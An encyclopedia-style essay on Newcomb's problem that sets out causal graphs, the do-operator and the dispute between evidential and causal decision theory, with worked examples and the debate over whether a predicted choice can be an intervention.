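# Can a Predicted Choice Be Treated as a Causal Intervention?

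## Newcomb's problem and the causal model of a choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. A person picks between two options after a highly reliable predictor has forecast her choice and acted on the forecast. William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised the problem, and according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published an article on it in 1969, and philosophers have argued ever since over whether a choice should be judged only by what it causes or also by what it is evidence of.

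Much of the recent argument relies on causal models, the diagrams and equations that researchers in several sciences use to tell causes from correlations. An intervention in such a model is a cause from outside that sets a variable's value and makes it independent of its usual causes. The standard example is a coin toss that decides which patients in a trial get the drug. The predictor in Newcomb's problem works from the usual causes of the agent's choice, so it could not foresee a choice that was independent of those causes. A free choice can still seem like something the agent introduces into the world from outside, and philosophers disagree on whether she may model it as an intervention.

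### Two boxes and two arguments

Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) includes a restatement of the problem by Nozick. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the second. A Being has correctly predicted many people's choices in this situation, and many of the chooser's own choices in other situations. He puts the million in the second box if he predicts that she will take only that box. He leaves it empty if he predicts that she will take both or let some random event decide. She knows all this, and he knows that she knows. He fills the second box or leaves it empty before she chooses.

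In most later versions the $1,000 is in plain view and the second box is opaque. Philosophers call taking only the opaque box one-boxing and taking both boxes two-boxing.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument favors taking both boxes because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. The expected-utility argument favors taking only the opaque box. That box is almost always full for people who take it alone and empty for people who take both, so the chooser should expect about $1,000,000 from one-boxing and about $1,000 from two-boxing.

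For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, the expected-utility argument favours one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever way she chooses. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000. The two are equal at p = 0.5005, and one-boxing is worth more at any higher p. Many of the magazine's readers did this calculation and saw no further difficulty. Of the first 148 who wrote in to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing, while most of the rest thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent.

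A natural repair is to use dominance reasoning only when the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts. Dominance would then not apply to Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the box are not independent of the choice. Nozick considered this rule and rejected it because of the following case. A man knows that his father is either S or T. Only S carried a gene that kills in middle age and also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should play baseball because choosing scholarship would be a sign that S is his father. The choice of career is evidence about who his father is, but that was settled long ago. On Nozick's view, what matters is whether the act influences the state, not just whether it changes our estimate of the state. He also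 warned against simply applying the verdict in a clear case to an unclear one, since whatever makes the first case clear may be a reason to decide the second differently.

Nozick found that hardly any of the two-boxers who wrote to him explained where one-boxers go wrong. One exception was William Bamberger, an economist. He argued that the one-boxer calculates the average payoff of the people who make each choice, when she needs the payoff that each choice would bring to one given individual. The theory of causal models later made this distinction precise.

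### Observing a choice and setting it

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. "Direct" is relative to the variables that the modeller has chosen to include. Newcomb's problem needs five:

- C, the chooser's disposition: 1 for one-boxing, 2 for two-boxing
- A, her choice, with the same two values
- P, the prediction, with the same two values
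- B, the opaque box: full if P = 1, empty if P = 2
- V, the payoff

The arrows form two chains from C, C → A → V and C → P → B → V. There is no arrow from A to P, because the prediction comes first. Schwarz (2017), in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, calls this common-cause structure the obvious hypothesis about the problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, draw nearly the same graph with a "predisposition" in place of C. The example of the scholar and the baseball player has the same fork, with the gene in place of C, the career in place of A, and the early death in place of the box.

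No model includes every cause. A model of Newcomb's problem might leave out a twitch in the chooser's muscles or a misreading by the predictor's instruments. An error term represents a variable's omitted causes, which the modeller assumes are independent of the causes the model includes. Each variable is then a function of its direct causes in the model and its error term.

Under the Causal Markov Condition, which links the causal graph to probabilities, a variable is probabilistically independent of everything that is not its effect, given its direct causes. Stern explains in *The Chances of Choices* that two variables in a graph can be correlated only if one causes the other, they share a cause, or an effect they share has been conditioned on. A and P share the cause C, so the condition allows them to be correlated. It also entails that C screens off the correlation, meaning the correlation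 disappears once C is known.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives two current justifications for the condition. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop the graphs, treats it as a theorem about models in which every variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term, with the error terms independent of one another. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat it as closer to an empirical assumption, one that every randomised trial already relies on. Quantum correlations are the best-known case where the condition fails. It can also fail when a common cause is described too coarsely, because the description need not screen off the effects from one another, and this matters for Newcomb's problem. If C records only "leans towards one box" while the predictor reads finer detail that also shapes the choice, A and P will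 stay correlated even given C. C therefore has to describe the disposition fully enough to capture what the predictor and the choice have in common.

With the condition in place, the probability of any complete course of events is a product with one factor for each variable:

Pr(C, A, P, B, V) = Pr(C) × Pr(A | C) × Pr(P | C) × Pr(B | P) × Pr(V | A, B)

Now consider a barometer. Somebody who sees the needle fall should expect a storm, because low pressure causes both. Somebody who pushes the needle down with a finger learns nothing about the weather. Observing a variable gives information about its causes and about their other effects; setting the variable from outside gives neither. Pearl writes do(A=a) for setting. On the graph, do(A=a) deletes every arrow into A and leaves the other arrows alone. In the formula, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and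 Evidential Decision Theory*, define the operation, it strikes out the factor for A and writes the value a wherever A still occurs:

Pr(C, P, B, V | do(A=a)) = Pr(C) × Pr(P | C) × Pr(B | P) × Pr(V | a, B)

The expression "do(A=a)" describes a change to the original model, not an event in it, so conditioning on it is not ordinary conditioning, despite the vertical bar. Ordinary conditioning can give the same numbers if we add a variable I to the graph, with an arrow into A and no arrow into I. This variable has three values: "off", 1 and 2. When I is "off", A depends on C as before. When I is 1 or 2, A takes that same value whatever the value of C. Because I has no causes in the graph, the Causal Markov Condition makes it independent of C, P and B, so long as the chooser has no information yet about her act or its effects. Conditioning on I=a therefore leaves the probability of a full box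 unchanged, as do(A=a) does. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern uses such a variable and notes that his points carry over to the do-notation with some translation.

A hard intervention on a variable cuts off all its usual causes, while a soft intervention influences the variable and leaves those causes in place. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an experiment gives some parolees regular cash payments, which raise their income, but their income still depends on savings, job training and family. In Newcomb's problem, a friend's argument for two-boxing just before the choice would normally be a soft intervention, because it changes the probability of two-boxing but the choice still depends partly on the chooser's disposition.

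The two main decision theories can now go into one notation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act that the agent expects to bring about the best results, ignoring correlations that the act does not cause. CDT has several formulations, and this one uses the do-operator:

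EDT: choose the a that maximises Σ Pr(B=b | A=a) × V(a, b)

CDT: choose the a that maximises Σ Pr(B=b | do(A=a)) × V(a, b)

The sums run over the two states of the box, and V(a, b) is the entry in the payoff table. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, defends a formula of the second kind, arguing that conditioning on acts leads to absurdities such as patients avoiding the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill. Everitt and colleagues trace the difference between the rules to how they weight the hidden state, here the disposition, when averaging over it. EDT weights each disposition by its probability given the act, Pr(C | A=a), whereas CDT uses its unconditional probability, Pr(C).

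### One example, computed both ways

Suppose the chooser is sure of the graph and considers the two dispositions equally likely, so Pr(C=1) = 0.5. The choice A always follows the disposition C, and the prediction P matches C 99% of the time. Schwarz points out that a predictor can err either because it has imperfect access to C or because the choice does not always follow C. In this example, all the error comes from imperfect access, so P has an error term and A has none.

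Take conditioning first. Since A always equals C, learning that A=1 makes it certain that C=1:

Pr(C=1 | A=1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The box is then full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Learning that A=2 makes it certain that C=2, so the box is full only if the predictor has erred, which has probability 0.01. Two-boxing is therefore worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000.

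Now set A from outside. With the arrow from C to A gone, the act carries no information about C, and each disposition keeps its probability of 0.5:

Pr(B=full | do(A=a)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

If the opaque box has a 0.5 probability of containing $1,000,000 whichever act is chosen, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

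| | Full box if one-boxing | Full box if two-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on A | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Setting A | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The even split does not affect the ranking. If the chooser were 99% sure that the box is full, CDT would give $990,000 for taking one box and $991,000 for taking both. The gap is always the $1,000 in the visible box, because the probability of the million under do(A=a) is the same for both acts. This is the same reasoning as the dominance argument. The EDT figures do not depend on the split either, provided that neither disposition has probability zero, because each act completely reveals the disposition.

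Both calculations use the same payoffs, spread of dispositions, predictor with a 99% record, and rule for filling the box. They differ only in the factor Pr(A | C), so in this example EDT and CDT disagree only about whether to keep the arrow from C to A when working out the value of an act. An EDT agent who believed there was no such arrow would find by ordinary conditioning that one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, and she would take both boxes. If a CDT agent kept the arrow, her figures would be $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

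Most of the $501,000 comes from one case, in which the chooser is disposed to one-box, the predictor detects this and fills the box, and she takes both boxes anyway. Under do(A=2) that case has probability 0.5 × 0.99 and contributes $495,495. In the original model its probability is zero, because nobody disposed to one-box ever takes both boxes. A two-boxer will reply that asking what an act would achieve means including such cases, whether or not the agent is going to perform the act, while a one-boxer will object that the sum depends on a case that never occurs.

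A soft intervention gives a third pair of figures. Suppose the friend's last-minute argument persuades one in five of those with the one-boxing disposition to take both boxes, and persuades nobody to switch the other way. One in six two-boxers then has the one-boxing disposition. Conditional on two-boxing, the probability that the box is full is about 0.17, so two-boxing is worth about $174,000. One-boxing is still worth $990,000. The correlation is weaker but remains, and the two rules would agree only if the intervention completely cut the link between disposition and choice.

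### Is she intervening, should she think so, and may she reckon as if she were?

Schwarz warns that "intervention" and "do" are technical terms in causal modeling, and that a genuine choice is not obviously an intervention in the technical sense. In ordinary English, a person who makes a real choice does intervene in the course of events. This ordinary sense makes it easy to confuse three questions that need separate answers, and Stern's *The Chances of Choices* helps distinguish them.

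The choice is in fact an intervention only if something outside the model sets A and overrides C. In the worked example nothing does, because A is stipulated to follow C without exception. In a real case, it would depend on what causes people to act as they do and which of those causes the predictor has access to.

Whether an agent should believe that she is intervening depends on her evidence, so the answer can differ from whether she is in fact intervening. A patient in a blinded trial, for example, may not know that a coin toss decided her treatment. The agent's belief matters because it changes which causal graph she accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana and to give her a migraine, but the banana itself is harmless. Eating a banana adds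 one unit of utility for her, and a migraine subtracts twenty. Her probability of a migraine is about 0.65 conditional on eating a banana and about 0.12 conditional on abstaining, so under EDT she should abstain. If an intervention determines whether she eats, the probability is 0.26 either way, so under CDT she should eat. But if Cheryl knows that she is intervening, she will no longer accept a graph with an arrow from the deficiency to the banana. Her conditional probabilities will then equal her do-probabilities, and she should eat under both theories.

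The chooser in Newcomb's problem would find it harder to hold the same belief, that she is intervening. Stern observes that she would then have to regard the predictor as unable to predict her. But she knows that the predictor reliably predicts people in her position, and nothing in the story suggests that she is an exception.

Another question is whether the chooser may evaluate her options as if she were intervening when she knows that she is not. People often reason this way about other things. A cook looking at a gas grill with a high flame may say that the meat would have been rare if the flame had been low. To check this, we can set the flame to low in the causal model, leave the gas supply and the meat unchanged, and compute the result, even if nobody has touched the grill. The chooser can compute Pr(B | do(A=a)) for each act in the same way, without claiming anything about what will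 cause her act.

The method does not settle whether to choose by these numbers. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), traced much of the dispute between EDT and CDT to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015), took up their idea that CDT is best understood through interventions. One can accept the graph and the arithmetic without accepting that reading. A chooser who knows that her disposition will fix her act may still think she should be guided by the comparison of $501,000 with $500,000. Another who accepts the same graph and has the same beliefs about herself may reject the comparison because nearly all of the $501,000 comes from a case she is certain will not occur.

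## The view that a genuine choice is an intervention

Some philosophers hold that a genuine choice is an intervention in the technical sense, meaning that nothing in the causal model causes it. If they are right, the chooser in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, even by the one-boxer's own rule of choosing the option she expects to leave her better off. Glymour and Meek proposed this argument in 1994, and Reuben Stern has since found gaps in it and tried to fill them.

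### One rule and two things to condition on

Causal decision theorists usually admit that one-boxers can expect to end up richer than two-boxers, but recommend two-boxing anyway. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern is unwilling to dismiss Newcomb's problem as a situation that rewards irrationality. He thinks defenders of two-boxing should either reconcile their advice with the truism that we should choose what we expect to leave us better off, or give a better explanation of why the truism fails.

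In the 1980s, Ellery Eells and Huw Price made an earlier attempt to reconcile the two, which relies on the chooser's self-knowledge. Once she notices that she is inclined to take one box, taking it should give her no further evidence about the prediction, because the predictor worked from the same inclination. Stern replies that this depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor also considers whether people follow through on their inclinations, her choice is still evidence about the prediction after she has taken her inclination into account.

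Glymour and Meek's argument does not depend on what the chooser can learn by introspection. It uses the variable I, which is "off" unless an intervention sets the choice. The argument has four steps:

1. Everyone should choose the option with the highest expected value, conditional on choosing it. This is EDT's rule, and both parties accept it.
2. The parties condition on different events. The one-boxer conditions on the act itself, A=1 or A=2. The two-boxer conditions on an intervention to perform the act, I=1 or I=2.
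3. By the Causal Markov Condition, the intervention is independent of the prediction, and so of what is in the box, as long as the chooser has no information yet about her act or its effects.
4. The opaque box is then exactly as likely to be full given I=1 as given I=2. Two-boxing adds $1,000 either way, so it has the higher conditional expected value.

In the worked example, the two-boxer's calculation gives the same figures as setting A, and the one-boxer's gives the same figures as conditioning on A. A single formula, adapted from Stern, covers both calculations:

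Choose the a that maximises Σ Pr(B=b | decide(a)) × V(a, b)

The one-boxer takes "decide(a)" to mean A=a, and the two-boxer takes it to mean I=a. Nothing in the formula favours either reading. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes Glymour and Meek, who locate the dispute in "a substantive difference about the causal processes at work" when somebody decides, not in the two camps' normative principles. The causal decision theorist thinks an intervention occurs at that moment, and the evidential decision theorist thinks none does.

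If this is correct, philosophers can ask what a decision is and what causes it, instead of relying on intuitions about which of two rules is more rational. The two-boxer also needs no special principle for step 3, because researchers rely on the same condition whenever they analyse a randomised trial. The argument also accounts for Nozick's verdict on the man who would choose baseball because scholarship would be a sign of his father's fatal gene. If his choice of career is an intervention, the gene has no influence on it. He therefore learns nothing about his father by choosing scholarship, and EDT's own rule lets him follow his preference.

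### Pearl on acts and decisions

In the lecture slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl distinguishes two ways of regarding the same behaviour. An onlooker can treat it as the product of its causes and learn about those causes from it. Pearl calls behaviour regarded this way a "compelled act" or "explained reaction". The person deliberating treats it as an option open to her, and the graph she reasons with has no arrows into the act, which Pearl calls a "free act" or "decision". The slides include a short verse from his book *Causality*, whose moral is that we should never use what an act reveals about its motives in deciding whether to perform it.

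The main example in the slides shows how badly a person can go wrong by ignoring this. Eighty patients, forty of each sex, either took a drug or did not:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| One sex | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| The other sex | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

A doctor has a new patient whose sex is missing from the record. If she conditions on treatment, using the bottom row, the drug appears to raise the probability of recovery from 0.4 to 0.5. But most of the patients who took the drug belonged to the sex that recovers more often with or without it. To find out what giving the drug would do, she should weight each sex by its share of all the patients, which is one half:

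Pr(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

Pr(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

The drug lowers the probability of recovery by as much as it had seemed to raise it. Pearl also shows that the right answer depends on the causal graph as well as the figures. If the two rows represented high and low blood pressure, and the drug worked partly by changing blood pressure, the doctor should use the bottom row and prescribe the drug.

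A one-boxer can agree with all of this. The doctor does not know the patient's sex, so her decision is no evidence of it, whatever earlier doctors did. An evidential decision theorist who used all of the doctor's evidence would also arrive at 0.4 and 0.5. The chooser in Newcomb's problem, however, has good evidence that the correlation between choice and prediction extends to her own choice. The medical case therefore shows that past correlations can mislead a decision-maker, but not that she should ignore a correlation she expects her own decision to fit.

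Pearl also does not claim that the person deliberating really stands outside the causal order. In the slides, he describes free will as an illusion that a theory of the mind should explain in computational terms, and he asks what the illusion is useful for and whether the distortion it produces is harmless. Glymour and Meek's two-boxer makes the stronger claim that an intervention actually occurs. Someone who instead defends two-boxing because it is useful to think of oneself as free needs to explain why this is still useful when a predictor pays $1,000,000 according to what one will actually do.

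### Choosing for the case in which she intervenes

The chooser in Newcomb's problem should doubt that she is intervening, so the fact that interventions are independent of predictions may seem not to help her.

In the reply Stern offers two-boxers, a choice is genuine only if none of the other factors under consideration causes it. The chooser should therefore be confident that she is not making a genuine choice. But the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, so any advice about what to choose can only be for the case in which she is making one. She should set aside every possibility in which she is not intervening and choose for her "intervening self", however improbable that case is. Stern adds that interventionists are not the only ones to doubt whether this is a genuine choice. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard formulation, and the philosopher Peter Slezak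 have raised the same doubt.

People sometimes reason this way. A driver who thinks her brakes have probably failed should ignore that more probable case and still press the pedal, because pressing it can make a difference only if the brakes work.

But the driver loses nothing in the case she ignores, whereas a two-boxer may lose a great deal. If the chooser in the worked example gives herself a 1% probability of intervening, split equally between the two acts, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.9851 conditional on one-boxing and 0.0149 conditional on two-boxing. If she counts every possibility, one-boxing is worth $985,100 and two-boxing $15,900. If she counts only the 1%, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. According to the reply, she should act on a $1,000 advantage in a case she considers very unlikely and disregard a $979,000 difference in the remaining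 99%.

The two-boxer will answer that in the remaining 99% she is not choosing, so advice has nothing to guide. The reply depends on this claim, which is hard to accept about someone who has understood the problem, compared the options and reached for a box because of the comparison. Stern himself once argued against it in *Decision and Intervention*, maintaining that Newcomb's problem can be specified so that the chooser should regard intervening as impossible, or be unsure whether she can intervene. He held that both versions are genuine decision problems and that a decision theory should give rational verdicts in them.

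### Independent on every hypothesis, correlated in belief

Step 3 of the argument also has a technical gap. The Causal Markov Condition is plausible as a claim about objective probabilities, such as the chance of rain or the frequency of a disease, but the expected values in decision theory use the chooser's own degrees of belief. Glymour and Meek assume that if two variables are causally unconnected, she should also treat them as independent in her beliefs. This assumption can fail when she is unsure what the objective probabilities are.

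Stern illustrates the point with two meteorologists. Both say that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai on 31 July are independent, but one gives each event a chance of 0.8 and the other gives each a chance of 0.4. You know that one of them is right and have no idea which, so your probability for bad air is 0.6. On the day, you see rain in New Orleans. The rain has no effect on the air in Shanghai, but it is evidence for the first meteorologist, whose probability of being right rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Your probability for bad air should then rise to about 0.67.

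The same thing can happen with an intervention and an outcome that it does not affect. In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz describes an agent deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking does not cause cancer and that a common cause, C, makes some people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. An intervention I determines whether she smokes, and I has no connection with C. Write O for the outcome. The agent considers two hypotheses about the chances equally likely:

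| | Chance of I=1 | Chance of O=1 |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On each hypothesis the intervention and the outcome are independent. Before she learns anything, her probability for each is the average of the two chances:

Pr(O=1) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Pr(I=1) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

If I=1 is true, H1 becomes more probable, because I=1 was much likelier on H1 than on H2. By Bayes' theorem:

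Pr(H1 | I=1) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9

Pr(H2 | I=1) = 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.1

H1 also gives O=1 a high chance, so the probability of the outcome rises too:

Pr(O=1 | I=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Learning of the intervention has raised the probability of the outcome from 0.5 to 0.82, although the agent is certain that neither influences the other and that they have no common cause. Under Glymour and Meek's rule, if she wants O=1, she has a strong reason to choose the act that I=1 brings about. Schwarz objects that she would then be acting on a spurious correlation, which a causal decision theory should prevent.

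His numbers favor one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. By the same arithmetic, the opaque box is full with probability 0.82 given an intervention to one-box and 0.18 given an intervention to two-box. One-boxing is then worth $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000. So a chooser would take one box even if she were certain that she was intervening and that the predictor could not foresee interventions.

Glymour and Meek mentioned a version of this difficulty, though Stern thinks they did not fully appreciate its importance. He developed it in an earlier article, *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), and answered it with a different formula for expected value. At that time he thought the objection defeated the plan of reaching two-boxing through EDT's rule.

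One reply to the objection is that the agent has accepted the wrong graph. If she treats two events as correlated, the graph ought to include a common cause, or an effect of both that she has already learned about. Perhaps some remote cause links the weather in New Orleans to the air in Shanghai. Stern answers that the example works just as well with rain in New Orleans and a European victory in the next World Cup. The forecasts are not a common effect of the two events, since they came first, and he sees no good general reason to suppose that a forecast must connect the events less directly. The uncertainty about the chances is enough to explain the correlation.

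Another way to resist is to deny that the agent should average the hypotheses. Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu (2019), in *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences*, represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions rather than a single one. For the agent in Schwarz's example, the set would contain one function for H1 and one for H2. The intervention and the outcome are independent under both functions, so the agent satisfies a subjective version of the Causal Markov Condition. They are correlated only if she averages the two functions.

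Their proposal suits an agent who has no view about which hypothesis is more likely, but the agent in the example does have a view, since she considers them equally likely. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues say they are undecided about this case. They think she would be unreasonable to ignore her probabilities for the hypotheses, but also that the subjective condition fails if a single blended function represents all her beliefs. They suggest that the set and the probabilities over it might together represent her beliefs, but their results do not cover beliefs with that structure.

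Stern thinks she may simply take the average. If you are evenly divided over whether a coin is fair or has two heads, you may surely give heads a probability of 0.75. He adds that even among philosophers who favour sets of probabilities, nearly all would average when the agent has definite opinions about how likely each hypothesis is. A further obstacle to using sets is that, according to *Imprecise Bayesian networks as causal models*, independence can mean several different things when probabilities are imprecise, and none of them gives a compelling basis for reading the graph causally. The two-boxer who gives up single probabilities would therefore have to rebuild the principle that made step 3 attractive.

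### Known chances and equal chances

Stern now thinks that the argument can survive if the two-boxer says more about what makes a choice genuine. In Schwarz's example the trouble starts because H1 and H2 disagree about the chance of the intervention, so that the intervention is evidence for one of them. Suppose that both hypotheses give I=1 a chance of 0.7 and still disagree about the outcome, with chances of 0.9 and 0.1. Then:

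Pr(H1 | I=1) = 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.5

Pr(O=1 | I=1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The intervention no longer favours either hypothesis, and the spurious correlation disappears. An appendix to Stern's article proves the general result. Let there be any number of hypotheses, and let w stand for the agent's probability for each one and Ch for the chances according to it. If all of them make the intervention independent of the box and give it the same chance c, then, for any state b of the box that the agent considers possible:

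Pr(I=a | B=b) = Σ w × c × Ch(B=b) / Σ w × Ch(B=b) = c

The sums run over the hypotheses, and c is the same in each term, so it factors out and the rest cancels. Learning the state of the box would not change the probability of the intervention, which means the two are independent in the agent's beliefs.

Stern uses "chance" to mean an objective probability that obeys the Causal Markov Condition and can depend on what evidence one takes into account. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, used the term in a better-known sense, in which any past event has a chance of 0 or 1. In Lewis's sense, the prediction would already have a chance of 0 or 1 when the chooser decides, and an event with such a chance cannot be correlated with anything. But the graph of Newcomb's problem requires the past prediction to still be correlated with the present choice.

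Stern considers two conditions on genuine choice, either of which would make the chances of the options the same on every hypothesis:

- **Chance Transparency:** a choice is genuine only if, for each option, the agent is certain what the chance is that she will take it.
- **Chance Indifference:** a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance.

Chance Transparency allows the chances to have any values, as long as the agent knows them. It draws support from a tradition in the philosophy of action, associated with Elizabeth Anscombe, which holds that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves. If people also know in this way how likely they are to choose each option, the condition holds whenever a person makes a genuine choice.

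That is a considerable extension. Someone deciding between two job offers knows that she is deciding, and may know which way she leans, without being certain whether her chance of accepting the first offer is 0.6 or 0.7. Under Chance Transparency she would not be making a genuine choice, so by the two-boxer's earlier reply, the standards of rational choice would not apply to her either. The condition also does not guarantee the causal decision theorist's advice for agents with exotic evidence, which is evidence about something that the choice will affect. For example, an oracle might tell a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight before she decides whether to smoke.

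Chance Indifference requires the options to have equal chances, so if there are two, each must have a chance of 0.5. An agent who believes that her choice meets this condition is therefore certain of the chances, so from her own point of view it also meets Chance Transparency. Stern regards Chance Indifference as close to common sense, because if a choice is really yours, the chances before you choose should not favour one option. He also argues that it gives interventionists a way to handle exotic evidence, since evidence that made the chances unequal would mean that the choice was no longer genuine.

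Under Chance Indifference, very few choices would be genuine. Upbringing, genes and personality all make people more likely to choose some things than others, and Stern acknowledges that the condition may seem too strict for this reason. An honest shopkeeper who gets a large note by mistake is far more likely to give it back than to keep it. Her honesty would prevent her from making a genuine choice under this condition, but most people would say that she chose well and that her character explains why.

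The condition also depends on how one counts the options. If a guest is offered tea or coffee, each must have a chance of 1/2, but if the host lists tea, black coffee and white coffee, each must have a chance of 1/3. The chance that the guest will take tea cannot be both 1/2 and 1/3, so the same situation would involve a genuine choice under one description but not the other. A defender of Chance Indifference needs a principled way to decide which list is right.

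Glymour and Meek might seem to need neither condition, because their definition gives interventions the same chance on every hypothesis. They treat the ordinary probabilities as those that hold when I is "off". Interventions are then merely hypothetical, and every hypothesis gives "off" a chance of 1 and gives I=1 and I=2 a chance of 0.

Stern shows that this would defeat the purpose of the argument. EDT's rule uses conditional probabilities in the standard sense, where the probability of a full box given I=1 is a fraction:

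Pr(B=full | I=1) = Pr(B=full and I=1) / Pr(I=1)

If I=1 has probability zero, the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. One can still say how probable a full box would be if somebody intervened, but that is a different kind of supposition, and it belongs to CDT. Stern thinks the same is true of the do-operator. The two-boxer would again be recommending an act because of what it would cause, when her aim was to use the rule that the one-boxer already accepts.

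By contrast, Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that the probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind. But to restore Glymour and Meek's single rule, the proposition conditioned on would have to yield the right probabilities and also describe what the agent does when she decides, and she would have to give it a probability above zero.

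The two-boxer who wants to keep EDT's rule must therefore hold that the chooser has some chance of intervening, and must add a condition such as Chance Transparency or Chance Indifference to rule out correlations like those Schwarz describes. Stern does not insist on these conditions, and he allows that Chance Indifference may be naive and probably false as an account of action. He thinks this criticism could start a new argument against CDT's recommendations, one based on the interventionist's own account of the dispute.

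## The view that a predicted choice is not an intervention

The predictor in Newcomb's problem could be right about an intervention only by luck, so if the chooser is intervening, she is an exception to the predictor's record of accuracy. Stern grants in *The Chances of Choices* that she has no reason to think she is an exception.

The predictor's record also limits how many choosers can be intervening. Suppose the predictor is right about everyone who does not intervene and about half of those who do, as it would be by chance if one-boxing and two-boxing were equally common. If a share s of choosers intervene, its accuracy is (1 − s) + s/2, or 1 − s/2. An accuracy of 99% then means that 2% of choosers intervene, or fewer if the predictor also makes errors about the others. A chooser who knows nothing special about herself should therefore be at most 2% confident that she is intervening.

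That limit depends on the even split. If 99 out of 100 people took both boxes, a predictor that always forecast two-boxing would be right 99% of the time without detecting anything, and everybody could be intervening. The argument therefore needs a predictor that is reliable for one-boxers and two-boxers separately, like the one in Newcomb's problem.

A two-boxer may answer that statistics about other people always leave room for an exception, but whether they do depends on how the problem is described. In his dissertation, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016), which contains an early version of *Decision and Intervention*, Stern notes that some versions of the problem make the predictor reliable about the particular person now facing the boxes, not just about people in that position generally. He thinks such versions rule out interventions by stipulation.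 Nozick's original comes close to this, since the Being has already predicted many of the chooser's own choices in other situations.

In *IDT again*, Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion without statistics. The chooser's decision can hardly belong to the error term of her act, which is where the interventionist wants to put it. Error terms are independent of the prediction, but the chooser should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she actually decides.

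### Where an intervention would have to come from

According to Stern, the chooser can reasonably model herself as intervening only if she believes that her act has causes the model leaves out, and that the intention she forms by deliberating is one of them. In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz raises an objection to each of these beliefs.

One objection is that interventions may be unavailable. In the worked example, the predictor errs only because it reads the disposition C imperfectly, so the choice A has no error term and only C can set it. No event in the world therefore corresponds to I=1 or I=2. The agent can still delete the arrow into A on paper, but if her decision rule requires conditioning on an intervention, she has nothing to condition on. A predictor's mistakes are therefore not in themselves a reason to think that anyone intervenes.

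The other objection, about eligibility, is that an intervention would be the wrong thing to evaluate even if one could occur. Let C be the chooser's general disposition to follow CDT or EDT, and suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations are independent of C, so they are interventions in the technical sense. But she does not control them, and they need not respond to her beliefs or desires. If she conditions on do(A=1), she is in effect calculating how much money to expect if a spasm moves her hand, which does not tell her what she should decide.

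To escape both objections, the two-boxer needs a cause of the choice that is the chooser's own doing but independent of everything the predictor reads. Her values, beliefs and habits of reasoning make the choice hers, but they are also the obvious things for a predictor to study. Both requirements can be met if the predictor reads only her general disposition and her reasoning on the day is independent of it. But the more her choice depends on that reasoning, the harder it is to explain how the predictor could be right 99% of the time.

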